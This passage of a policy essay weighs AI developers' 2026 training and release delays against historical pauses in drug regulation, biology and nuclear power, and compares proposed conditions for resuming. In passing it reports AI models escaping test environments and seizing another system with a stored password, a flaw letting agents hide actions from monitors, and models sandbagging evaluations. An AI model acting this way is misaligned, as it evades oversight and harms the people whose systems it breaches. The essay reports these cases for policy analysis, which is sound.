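He also says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. But Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed serious incidents in which four AI models escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that one early model found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. The company had responded by suspending some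 cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments, so these incidents may indeed not have caused the later delay.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of some new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, because it found that they did not meet the standard that more capable models need. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that this delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay at length but reports the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, when they apply to the start of pretraining. The essay does not give a length for the hold on releases.

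Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This measure best addresses the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company. It may also be costly, since Anthropic relies heavily on Claude to write its code and help with research. Amodei describes the company's delays to commercial release and internal use as costly but gives no figure for either.

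Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without human guidance.

The burden depends on how often Anthropic trains such models. If it trained one every seven weeks, its capability researchers would be without the newest model for two weeks in every seven. If it trained one every six months, they would be without it for about a thirteenth of the time. The rule therefore restrains the company most when progress is fastest, which is presumably when restraint is most needed.

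The exemption is sensible because safety researchers need the new model, but it creates a loophole. For example, a better method of finding errors in code could make a future model both safer and more capable. Anthropic has a strong reason to interpret the exemption generously. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

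### What outsiders can check

Much of this evidence depends on trusting the companies. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its progress on security and alignment is good enough. A company could choose a start date it never expected to meet, miss it for ordinary technical reasons and announce the delay as a safety measure.

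Some independent evidence supports the claim that Anthropic changed its plans. The prospectus had already mentioned that the company "recently" delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. Because false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did change something in its plans.

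The prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason for the delay, while the essay adds alignment and gives a minimum length of six weeks. They probably describe the same delay, but Anthropic could have expanded its purpose or length in the month between them. Legal liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it is little evidence that the safety work is good enough for training to begin.

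Critics also find the timing suspicious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, the Associated Press reports, which suggests that investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company at the close, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the essay.

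OpenAI ended its pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

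Outsiders can check a delayed release more easily than a delay to training or internal use, which leaves no public trace. A model's release date is public, and many customers would notice if Anthropic broke its promise to hold back a release, but they can't see whether the model was ready earlier or whether its new classifiers meet the required standard. The 14-day rule is especially hard to check, since a breach might only involve a few researchers using a model that they already have permission to use for something else.

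Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could check its compliance. They come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and have access similar to an employee's, according to Johnson. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say anyone will check compliance during the 14 days or publish a log. In earlier work at Anthropic, METR reported publicly on the pace of progress, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

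The criticism is right about what the public can currently verify, but it does not show that the delays are fictitious. Anthropic could answer much of it by giving the evaluators its planned start date and a written test before a delay begins, then letting them report whether it passed.

### Why these cases are weak evidence for longer delays

The companies chose when to delay, presumably at times when their business could withstand it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell while it postponed the model that would eventually replace them. A company with an ageing product and a rival about to overtake it might behave very differently. These cases therefore probably understate the commercial harm of a delay that the law required of every company, although such a law would also hold back each company's rivals.

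A public list of delays is also selective because companies have good reason to announce delays that make them look responsible, and less reason to disclose that managers refused a delay staff had asked for. Without a record of those refusals, nobody can estimate how often companies reject proposals to wait because of commercial pressure.

The longest of these delays, GPT-2's staged release, lasted less than nine months, and the later ones lasted from 11 days to about four months. The cases suggest that developers can add classifiers, isolate their computers and find software flaws in that time. They provide almost no evidence about whether a delay of several years would solve harder alignment problems, or whether a company could keep its researchers and investors that long.

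The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Releasing Mythos in February might have led to a wave of break-ins, or criminals might have made little use of it. GLM-5.3 could provide a rough comparison, since anyone can download its weights and run it without Anthropic's safeguards. If serious attacks increase sharply as people adopt it, the case for having held back Mythos will look stronger. But the increase would probably understate the harm avoided, because defenders had months to prepare that they would not have had in February.

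## What delays in other fields cost and how they ended

The AI developers' delays were too short to show what would be lost by waiting for years, or whether long pauses tend to end. Other fields have a longer record. Drug regulators have made companies wait since the 1960s, and economists have estimated the resulting losses. Biologists and a nuclear operator have stopped work for periods of seven months to just over three years, then resumed under new conditions.

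### The cost of slow drug approval

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Congress changed the law that year, after the drug thalidomide, taken by pregnant women, caused deformities in babies in Europe. The new law removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and let the FDA control how they tested it on patients.

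Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new drugs based on chemicals that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, he built a model from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. A comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

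Peltzman then used prices and sales to estimate how much new drugs were worth to patients beyond what they paid. He put the loss from the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, when Americans spent about $5 billion a year on prescriptions. Weaker competition between drug makers cost patients another $50 million.

The law also saved money that patients would have wasted on useless drugs, but Peltzman found the saving small. If many of the drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, but after four years sales had hardly changed. Using the American Medical Association's much harsher assessments, he estimated a saving of $100 million to $150 million a year, which he thought should be cut by more than half because patients were abandoning the bad drugs anyway. He concluded that the law was equivalent to a tax of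 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

Peltzman's method assumes that doctors and patients can tell within four years whether a drug works, which is often hard without a controlled trial. It also leaves out safety, the public's main concern after thalidomide. He wrote in 1973 that his separate analysis of unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs made the law look worse, but the figures above do not include that analysis.

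Most of the loss came from drugs that never appeared. If the law had only delayed every drug by two years, about the minimum delay Peltzman estimated, new drug introductions would have dipped and then recovered. Instead they kept falling, from 17 a year in 1963–66 to 15.3 in 1967–70. He also calculated that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, which probably made many projects not worth starting.

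His figures allow a rough comparison between delaying drugs and losing them. Before the law, one year's new drugs were worth about $490 million to patients over the drugs' lifetime. At his discount rate of 10 per cent, patients would have lost about $85 million of that from a two-year delay. They actually lost about $410 million, nearly five times as much. A rule meant to make companies wait can therefore make them give up if passing the test costs more than the product would earn. With AI, this is most likely to happen to small developers and models with modest sales.

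In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and the dates when companies withdrew unsafe drugs to estimate the effects. They measured health in life-years, each an extra year of life for one person.

| Effect of faster review | Estimate |
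|---|---|
| Gain to drug companies | $7 billion to $11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $7 billion to $20 billion |
| Health benefit equivalent to the combined gains | 140,000 to 310,000 life-years |
| Harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe | At most about 56,000 life-years |

Philipson and colleagues call the last figure an extreme upper bound because the calculation attributes every withdrawal to faster review and assumes the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. On these numbers, the smallest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the largest estimate of the harm.

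The upper bound may nevertheless be far too low, because it relies on injuries that people chose to report to the FDA, and most people don't. For the arthritis drug Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, voluntary reports implied about 1,350 deaths. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues used medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal. Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the loss would be about 620,000 life-years even at the lower estimate, twice the largest estimate of what faster review gained.

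Nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If faster review caused a fifth to a half of the drug's harm, that alone would cancel the whole benefit of reviewing drugs faster. But if the FDA would have approved Vioxx anyway a few months later, the delay would have prevented very little of the harm.

Vioxx also shows that a good record of quick approvals is weak evidence that speed is safe, because one mistake with a widely used drug can outweigh years of correct decisions. The same could be true of a widely used AI model.

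The harm from waiting also varies widely between products. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, whereas patients lose little if a near-copy of an existing drug arrives late. A uniform waiting period for AI models would not account for such differences.

### Three stops that ended

The drug studies provide little evidence about whether temporary stops end, because the FDA's rules are permanent. The three cases below each began as a stop that somebody meant to lift.

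| Stop | Length | Who decided when to resume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments, 1974–75 | About seven months | The scientists, then their main funder | Most work resumed under graded rules |
| Funding for some virus experiments, 2014–17 | Just over three years | The American government | Case-by-case review |
| Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, 2018–20 | About two and a half years | The nuclear regulator | Limited operation, then retirement |

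### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that it was safe for him and his staff.

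Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that two years after Berg held back, other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment and asking for the biological materials to do it. Berg was shocked, and he and his colleagues sought a collective halt.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Berg's group admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments faced "postponement or possibly abandonment".

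This end condition was vague, since nobody had defined "better" or "adequate". But the group also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave scientists a deadline for reconsidering. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead.

Strictly speaking, they had not met the first half of the condition. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate, and that biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They had met the second half only for the less dangerous experiments. The conference therefore replaced the single test for all experiments with four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than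 lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, and the highest required airlocks, filtered air and showers on leaving.

Scientists were still supposed to put off copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. An AI developer could end a delay in the same way, by resuming low-risk work and holding back the rest until it meets a set condition, much as OpenAI did in August 2026.

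Safeguards improved only a little during the seven months. The most important advance at Asilomar was realising that biologists could build bacteria and carrier DNA that multiply poorly outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but the bacteria and DNA were not ready, so riskier experiments had to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, they required a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the strictest level, researchers also had to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The best safeguard arrived after the general stop had ended. Until it was available, the graded rules protected people by holding back the experiments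 that needed it.

The National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, that it slowed progress briefly, and that within a few years experience showed the dangers to be minimal. It doesn't estimate how much work was lost. The moratorium probably prevented little or no harm, but it was still a reasonable choice, because the scientists could not have known this at the time and it delayed their work by only months. It also helped to reassure the public. American politicians proposed laws to control the research, but none passed.

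The people who judged whether to resume the experiments were largely those who wanted to do them, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. But NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. No single funder has that power over AI developers.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The next pause in biology came in October 2014, when the White House halted new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new abilities. The halt covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. Earlier that year, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories had alarmed officials.

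The pause was to end once there was a new policy for deciding which of these experiments to fund, following a study of their risks and benefits. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a policy in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. The policy required a government panel to review the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them and to consider, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

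A condition of this kind is easier to meet than a scientific one, because officials only have to write a policy. Meeting it also proves less. The pause gave the government a better way to choose experiments, but it did not in itself make laboratories any better at containing a virus. Similarly, if an AI developer ended a delay by setting up a review board, its safety would depend on how often the board said no.

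The pause stopped about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. The rest were held up for more than three years. They did not restart automatically when the pause ended, because any that fell under the new policy also had to pass the panel's review. Nobody has shown what discoveries or accidents the delay prevented.

The settlement did not last either. A pause can return if people in power do not trust the arrangement that ended it, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a replacement policy.

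### The Hunterston B reactors

In March 2018 the energy company EDF shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland, for an inspection. The reactor's core consisted of thousands of graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and for the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. The inspectors found more cracks in the bricks than EDF had predicted, and more than the reactor's existing safety case allowed. A severe earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and keep the control rods from dropping in. EDF shut down Reactor 4 for its own inspection that October, and both reactors stayed shut.

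EDF could restart the reactors only after it produced a new safety case that satisfied the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the company. The condition was demanding but clear. In August 2019, the regulator allowed Reactor 4 to run again for about four months. In August 2020, it allowed Reactor 3 to run again for about six months, and it later approved further limited periods for both.

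EDF could not repair the cracked graphite, so the delay improved only the evidence about the reactors' safety. Engineers inspected more of the bricks, refined their computer models and shook a scale model of a cracked core to see whether the channels stayed open. They used the results to argue that the reactor could safely tolerate more cracks than the old limit allowed. Much testing of AI models is similar, since an evaluation can make a developer more confident in a model without making the model safer.

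Relaxing a limit in this way is legitimate if the old one was needlessly strict, but the operator can also use it to rationalise what it wants to do. At Hunterston, the regulator could refuse permission, and it approved only short periods of operation, after which EDF had to inspect the core again. A developer could similarly resume with a model for a few months and stop unless new tests justified continuing.

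Reactor 3 would have generated about 10 terawatt-hours of electricity at full power during its long shutdown. It never had the chance to make up most of that output, because EDF decided in August 2020 to close the station by January 2022, about a year earlier than planned. One might expect HSE to class the output as deferred production, since graphite deteriorates mainly through use. Reactor 3 closed in November 2021 and Reactor 4 in January 2022.

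The station was retired after the long wait, but waiting achieved more than closing it in 2018 would have, because each reactor produced electricity for at least two more periods. It is less clear whether the extra electricity was worth the cost of keeping the station staffed and preparing the safety case.

### Why AI may turn out differently

Competition put much less pressure on these stops than it puts on AI developers. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, so nobody was losing customers. EDF's rivals could sell more electricity while Hunterston was shut, but they could not use the time to build a more powerful reactor and permanently take EDF's market. American drug companies and their competitors have to wait for the same regulator. The gain-of-function pause is closer to AI, because it did not bind foreign laboratories or research without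 American government funding, but those laboratories were not competing for a market worth billions of dollars.

AI also changes much faster than reactor cores do. EDF's engineers studied the same two cores throughout, and these hardly changed while they were shut down. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow about 140-fold in the two and a half years that Reactor 3 was shut down. A safety case for a withheld model might still be valid after that long, but a safety case for whatever the developer planned to train next would not be.

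The hazards were also easier to study. Engineers can count cracks, and biologists can measure what share of a bacterial strain survives outside the laboratory. Even the recombinant-DNA researchers, who knew very little about their hazard at first, could do small experiments under containment and relax the rules as results came in. AI developers can also begin with small tests, but a frontier model, unlike a weakened bacterium, might behave differently because it is being tested.

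## Proposals for when a delay should end, and arguments for never resuming

A frontier model is harder to study than cracked graphite or a weakened bacterium, so people disagree about what a developer should have to show before it resumes. A good condition for ending a delay is measurable, achievable and applied by a trustworthy judge, and it includes a rule for what happens if developers never meet it. Every current proposal falls short on at least one of these requirements, and a few people would rather developers never resumed.

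### Resuming when safeguards match capabilities

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He distinguishes this from a halt, since companies would keep training models. They would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two before models reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

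His second essay, in November, proposed five principles for legislation, listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and independent evaluators would work inside the company. A much more capable model could not be used to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period. Finally, the authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a power to block deployment but not training.

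The main attraction of this condition is that the delay lasts as long as the problem does. 80,000 Hours compares it to requiring builders to prove that a skyscraper is sound before they add more floors. A company with good evidence of safety would hardly wait, while one with a fault that takes three years to fix would wait three years. A pause of fixed length would delay the first company unnecessarily and might end before the second had fixed its fault.

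It is hard to know when the standard has been met. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good score would have kept them out of use, so a reassuring result may mean little. Checkpoints based on capabilities also tend to apply late, when the weights already exist and somebody could steal them. Amodei's requirement for an assessment before training helps with this, but the assessors would have to predict the behaviour of a model that nobody has built.

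Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He also doubts that risk reports would be hard to game. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law on frontier AI and another that it wrote for itself, which he takes as a sign that companies will satisfy the law with one document while working from another. This is a good reason for independent audits, which Amodei also wants, though auditors can only enforce a standard if it is clear what would count as failing it.

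One response is to accept rough standards and improve them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them often, much as they develop their products. This avoids waiting decades for a perfect test, but a company that revises its own commitments can weaken them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, an early commitment of this kind.

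A milder proposal would delay only release, not development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI companies to pharmaceutical laboratories, which can invent dangerous compounds freely because regulators review drugs before they reach pharmacies. The comparison works for misuse by customers, but it fails for a model that could escape from the laboratory or help build a more dangerous successor there, because no experimental drug can do either.

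Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must set criteria in advance for the risks they will accept, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce them before proceeding. It might add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it before assessing the risks again.

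The rule sets no time limit. Its weakness is that the developer writes the criteria and is the first to judge whether it has met them, so a company with lax criteria could follow the rule and never have to wait.

### Limiting research instead of judging safety

The AI Futures Project thinks safety tests are currently the wrong basis for setting the pace of AI development. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a well-run government would ideally set the pace according to risk, but fears that such subjective decisions leave too much room for incompetent or malicious officials. Lifland expects that people will inevitably dispute these decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies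 even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

An inspector can check a cap on research computing without settling any argument about alignment. Under the group's proposal that companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, a company with a million chips could use at most 300,000 for research, regardless of its safety test results. The drawback is that the cap would slow a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with none.

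Computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress. 80,000 Hours compares a cap to rationing a car's fuel while engineers keep improving the engine, and cites DeepSeek, which matched leading American models in early 2025 with reportedly far less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company under a fixed cap could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. A cap on computing for all research limits progress more effectively than a cap on single training runs, because the experiments that produce more efficient methods also need chips.

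Inspectors would also need access to the data centres. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper makes this objection to limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but it applies equally to a research cap, because someone has to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. Evaluators inside the companies could do this in the United States, but verifying it in China would be much harder.

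Even with a cap, people must still decide when the slowdown should end. Lifland wants nobody to develop AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to do so safely, and he doesn't believe this is only a year or two away, even if AI helps with the research. His end condition is as hard to measure as Amodei's, but the cap adds time in which nobody has to rely on today's safety tests.

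Lifland would start with an American pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. The pause could therefore end before anyone had solved alignment, but development would then resume because of China's decision, while it was still dangerous.

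Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's preferred outcome, Plan A, as a pause of a couple of years by the US and China. The writer likes the plan's economic optimism but says it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders put politics and greed aside.

Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, take a position between these. They call slowing AI a drastic step and would not take it yet, but they want the government to define now which kinds of automated AI research would be severely risky. Such a threshold might suit people who disagree about the future, because someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development loses nothing by agreeing to a limit that takes effect only if it does. Once the limit applied, Fist and Khan would move staff and computing power to safety work and to spreading existing AI through the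 economy, so that overall innovation need not slow.

### Prohibition until superintelligence is shown to be safe

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which should end only when most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. Under Amodei's principles, the authorities must find that a model falls short before they can block it. The Statement instead puts the burden of proof on supporters of superintelligence, who must make their case before the ban is lifted.

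In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into effect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Earlier draft treaties include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

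The 2025 draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies could keep using it but could not train another with that much computation. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

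The draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but without it the limit on training would soon have little effect. If efficiency tripled every year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much after five years as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ does now.

They suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

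- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious, globally monitored project exists to carry out the development

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The treaty has no expiry date. Its Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, so either country could block a proposal to relax it. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even then, the remaining members could attack its facilities as a last resort if it tried to build superintelligence.

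Scher and colleagues defend a long halt on the grounds that nobody knows in advance how hard alignment will be. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough. Leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still shorten it if the work goes well. Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police the use of AI as well as its training.

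However, the treaty may make its own end condition harder to meet. Researchers need years of success on alignment to meet it, but they could study only existing models and small new ones. Methods that work on those might fail on a far more capable model. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a weaker objection than it would have been in 2023, because existing models are already good subjects for research. Still, someone would eventually have to decide whether to rely on the results for a system that nobody had been allowed to test.

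The ban could also end before its condition is met. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and would create powers that governments could abuse, though they think the present course is more likely to concentrate power permanently than the treaty is.

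Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and he gives three reasons. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. If every country stopped, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included everyone. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay lists a full pause as the highest of four levels of possible agreement with China, so he may not rule one out in principle.

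The feasibility of any such agreement could change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues against dismissing the possibility of extraordinary efforts, because political will might change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world.

### Stopping alone, and giving up for good

Some people want companies to stop without waiting for an agreement. Scott Alexander, arguing against this position, named it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he describes it in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that a company convinced of the danger must stop even if its rivals continue, that its employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a country convinced of the danger should restrict AI whatever other countries do. Jacob Coxon did something close to this in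 September 2026, when he left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

Alexander fears that if no worldwide pause came, SURA would leave no careful companies at the frontier. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and thinks a really good effort without a worldwide pause would have at least a 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

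Whether stopping alone makes sense depends largely on that disagreement. Suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a worldwide pause from 10 to 15 per cent, and humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the pause happens. Suppose the campaign also weakens careful companies, which cuts the chance of surviving without a pause by a fifteenth. If that chance was originally 75 per cent, the campaign lowers the overall chance of survival from 77 to 74 per cent. If it was 20 per cent, the campaign raises the overall chance from about 27 to 30 per cent. This invented example shows why people who think alignment is nearly hopeless favour SURA, while people who expect careful companies to succeed do not.

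Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would hurt the fallback if everyone careful followed it, but expects a moderate amount of it to help with both outcomes. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway. He thinks a person might still decide to take part after weighing the consequences, but should not pretend that doing so is innocent.

SURA does not include a condition for resuming, so it is closer to giving up than to a delay. Even so, very few authors argue that humanity should give up advanced AI permanently. The computer scientist Bill Joy came close in 2000, when he urged people to relinquish technologies too dangerous to develop, including intelligent robots that could copy themselves. A more recent essay, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, argues against treating AGI as inevitable. It attributes much of the pressure to build AGI to a coordination problem,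 in which nobody wants to hold back while others move ahead, and to a cultural belief that technological progress is inevitable and good. If that is right, people could choose never to build AGI, but this does not show that they should.

The best argument for never resuming is that some problems may have no solution. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks some risks will probably remain unacceptable without a pause of several decades. To treat AI systems well, people may first need to understand consciousness, which philosophers have failed to explain. AGI may also favour concentrated power, a problem that may have no good solution. Dai argues only for a long pause, but if one of these problems is insoluble, a pause that lasts until it is solved will never end.

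But nobody can know today that these problems are insoluble, and a pause without a fixed end keeps open the option of resuming if they are solved. Someone who prefers permanent renunciation must believe that future decision-makers are more likely to resume by mistake than to find a real solution. That worry is reasonable if a company judges its own progress, but less so if the judge is a body with no stake in the answer.

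### The end conditions compared

| Condition for going ahead | Can anyone measure it? | Who judges? | Can developers meet it? | What if they don't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards match capabilities (Amodei) | Partly; poorly for alignment | Public authorities | Probably for misuse, unknown for alignment | Authorities can keep blocking the model |
| 60 to 90 days have passed (Amodei) | Yes | A public agency | Always | The agency can extend the wait |
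| Risks meet the developer's criteria (EU code) | Depends on the criteria | The developer, under EU supervision | Depends on the criteria | The developer must reduce the risk first |
| High confidence in safety (Lifland) | No agreed measure | Not settled | After many years | The pause continues, unless China races |
| Scientific consensus and public support (Statement on Superintelligence) | Surveys could measure both roughly | Nobody named | Unknown | The ban continues |
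| A record of success on alignment, with strong controls (Scher and colleagues) | Partly | The United States and China together | Perhaps after decades | The ban continues, unless the treaty fails |
| None (SURA) | Nothing to measure | The company | Does not apply | The company stays stopped |

The conditions that are easiest to check have the least to do with safety. A 90-day wait is easy to verify, but a dangerous model may be just as dangerous when the wait ends. Expert consensus is more closely related to safety, but experts could argue indefinitely, and the Statement does not say how many would have to agree. Amodei's principles address this by combining a judgement about safety with a fixed minimum wait, which guarantees time for testing even if the judges are lenient.

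What happens in a deadlock also matters. Under the treaty, the ban would stay if the United States and China disagreed about the evidence, whereas under Amodei's principles a company might go ahead if the authorities could not agree that its model was unsafe. Anyone who thinks a premature release would be much worse than a long delay should want the treaty's rule for the most dangerous systems, and could accept Amodei's for ordinary ones.

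### The case against slowing down

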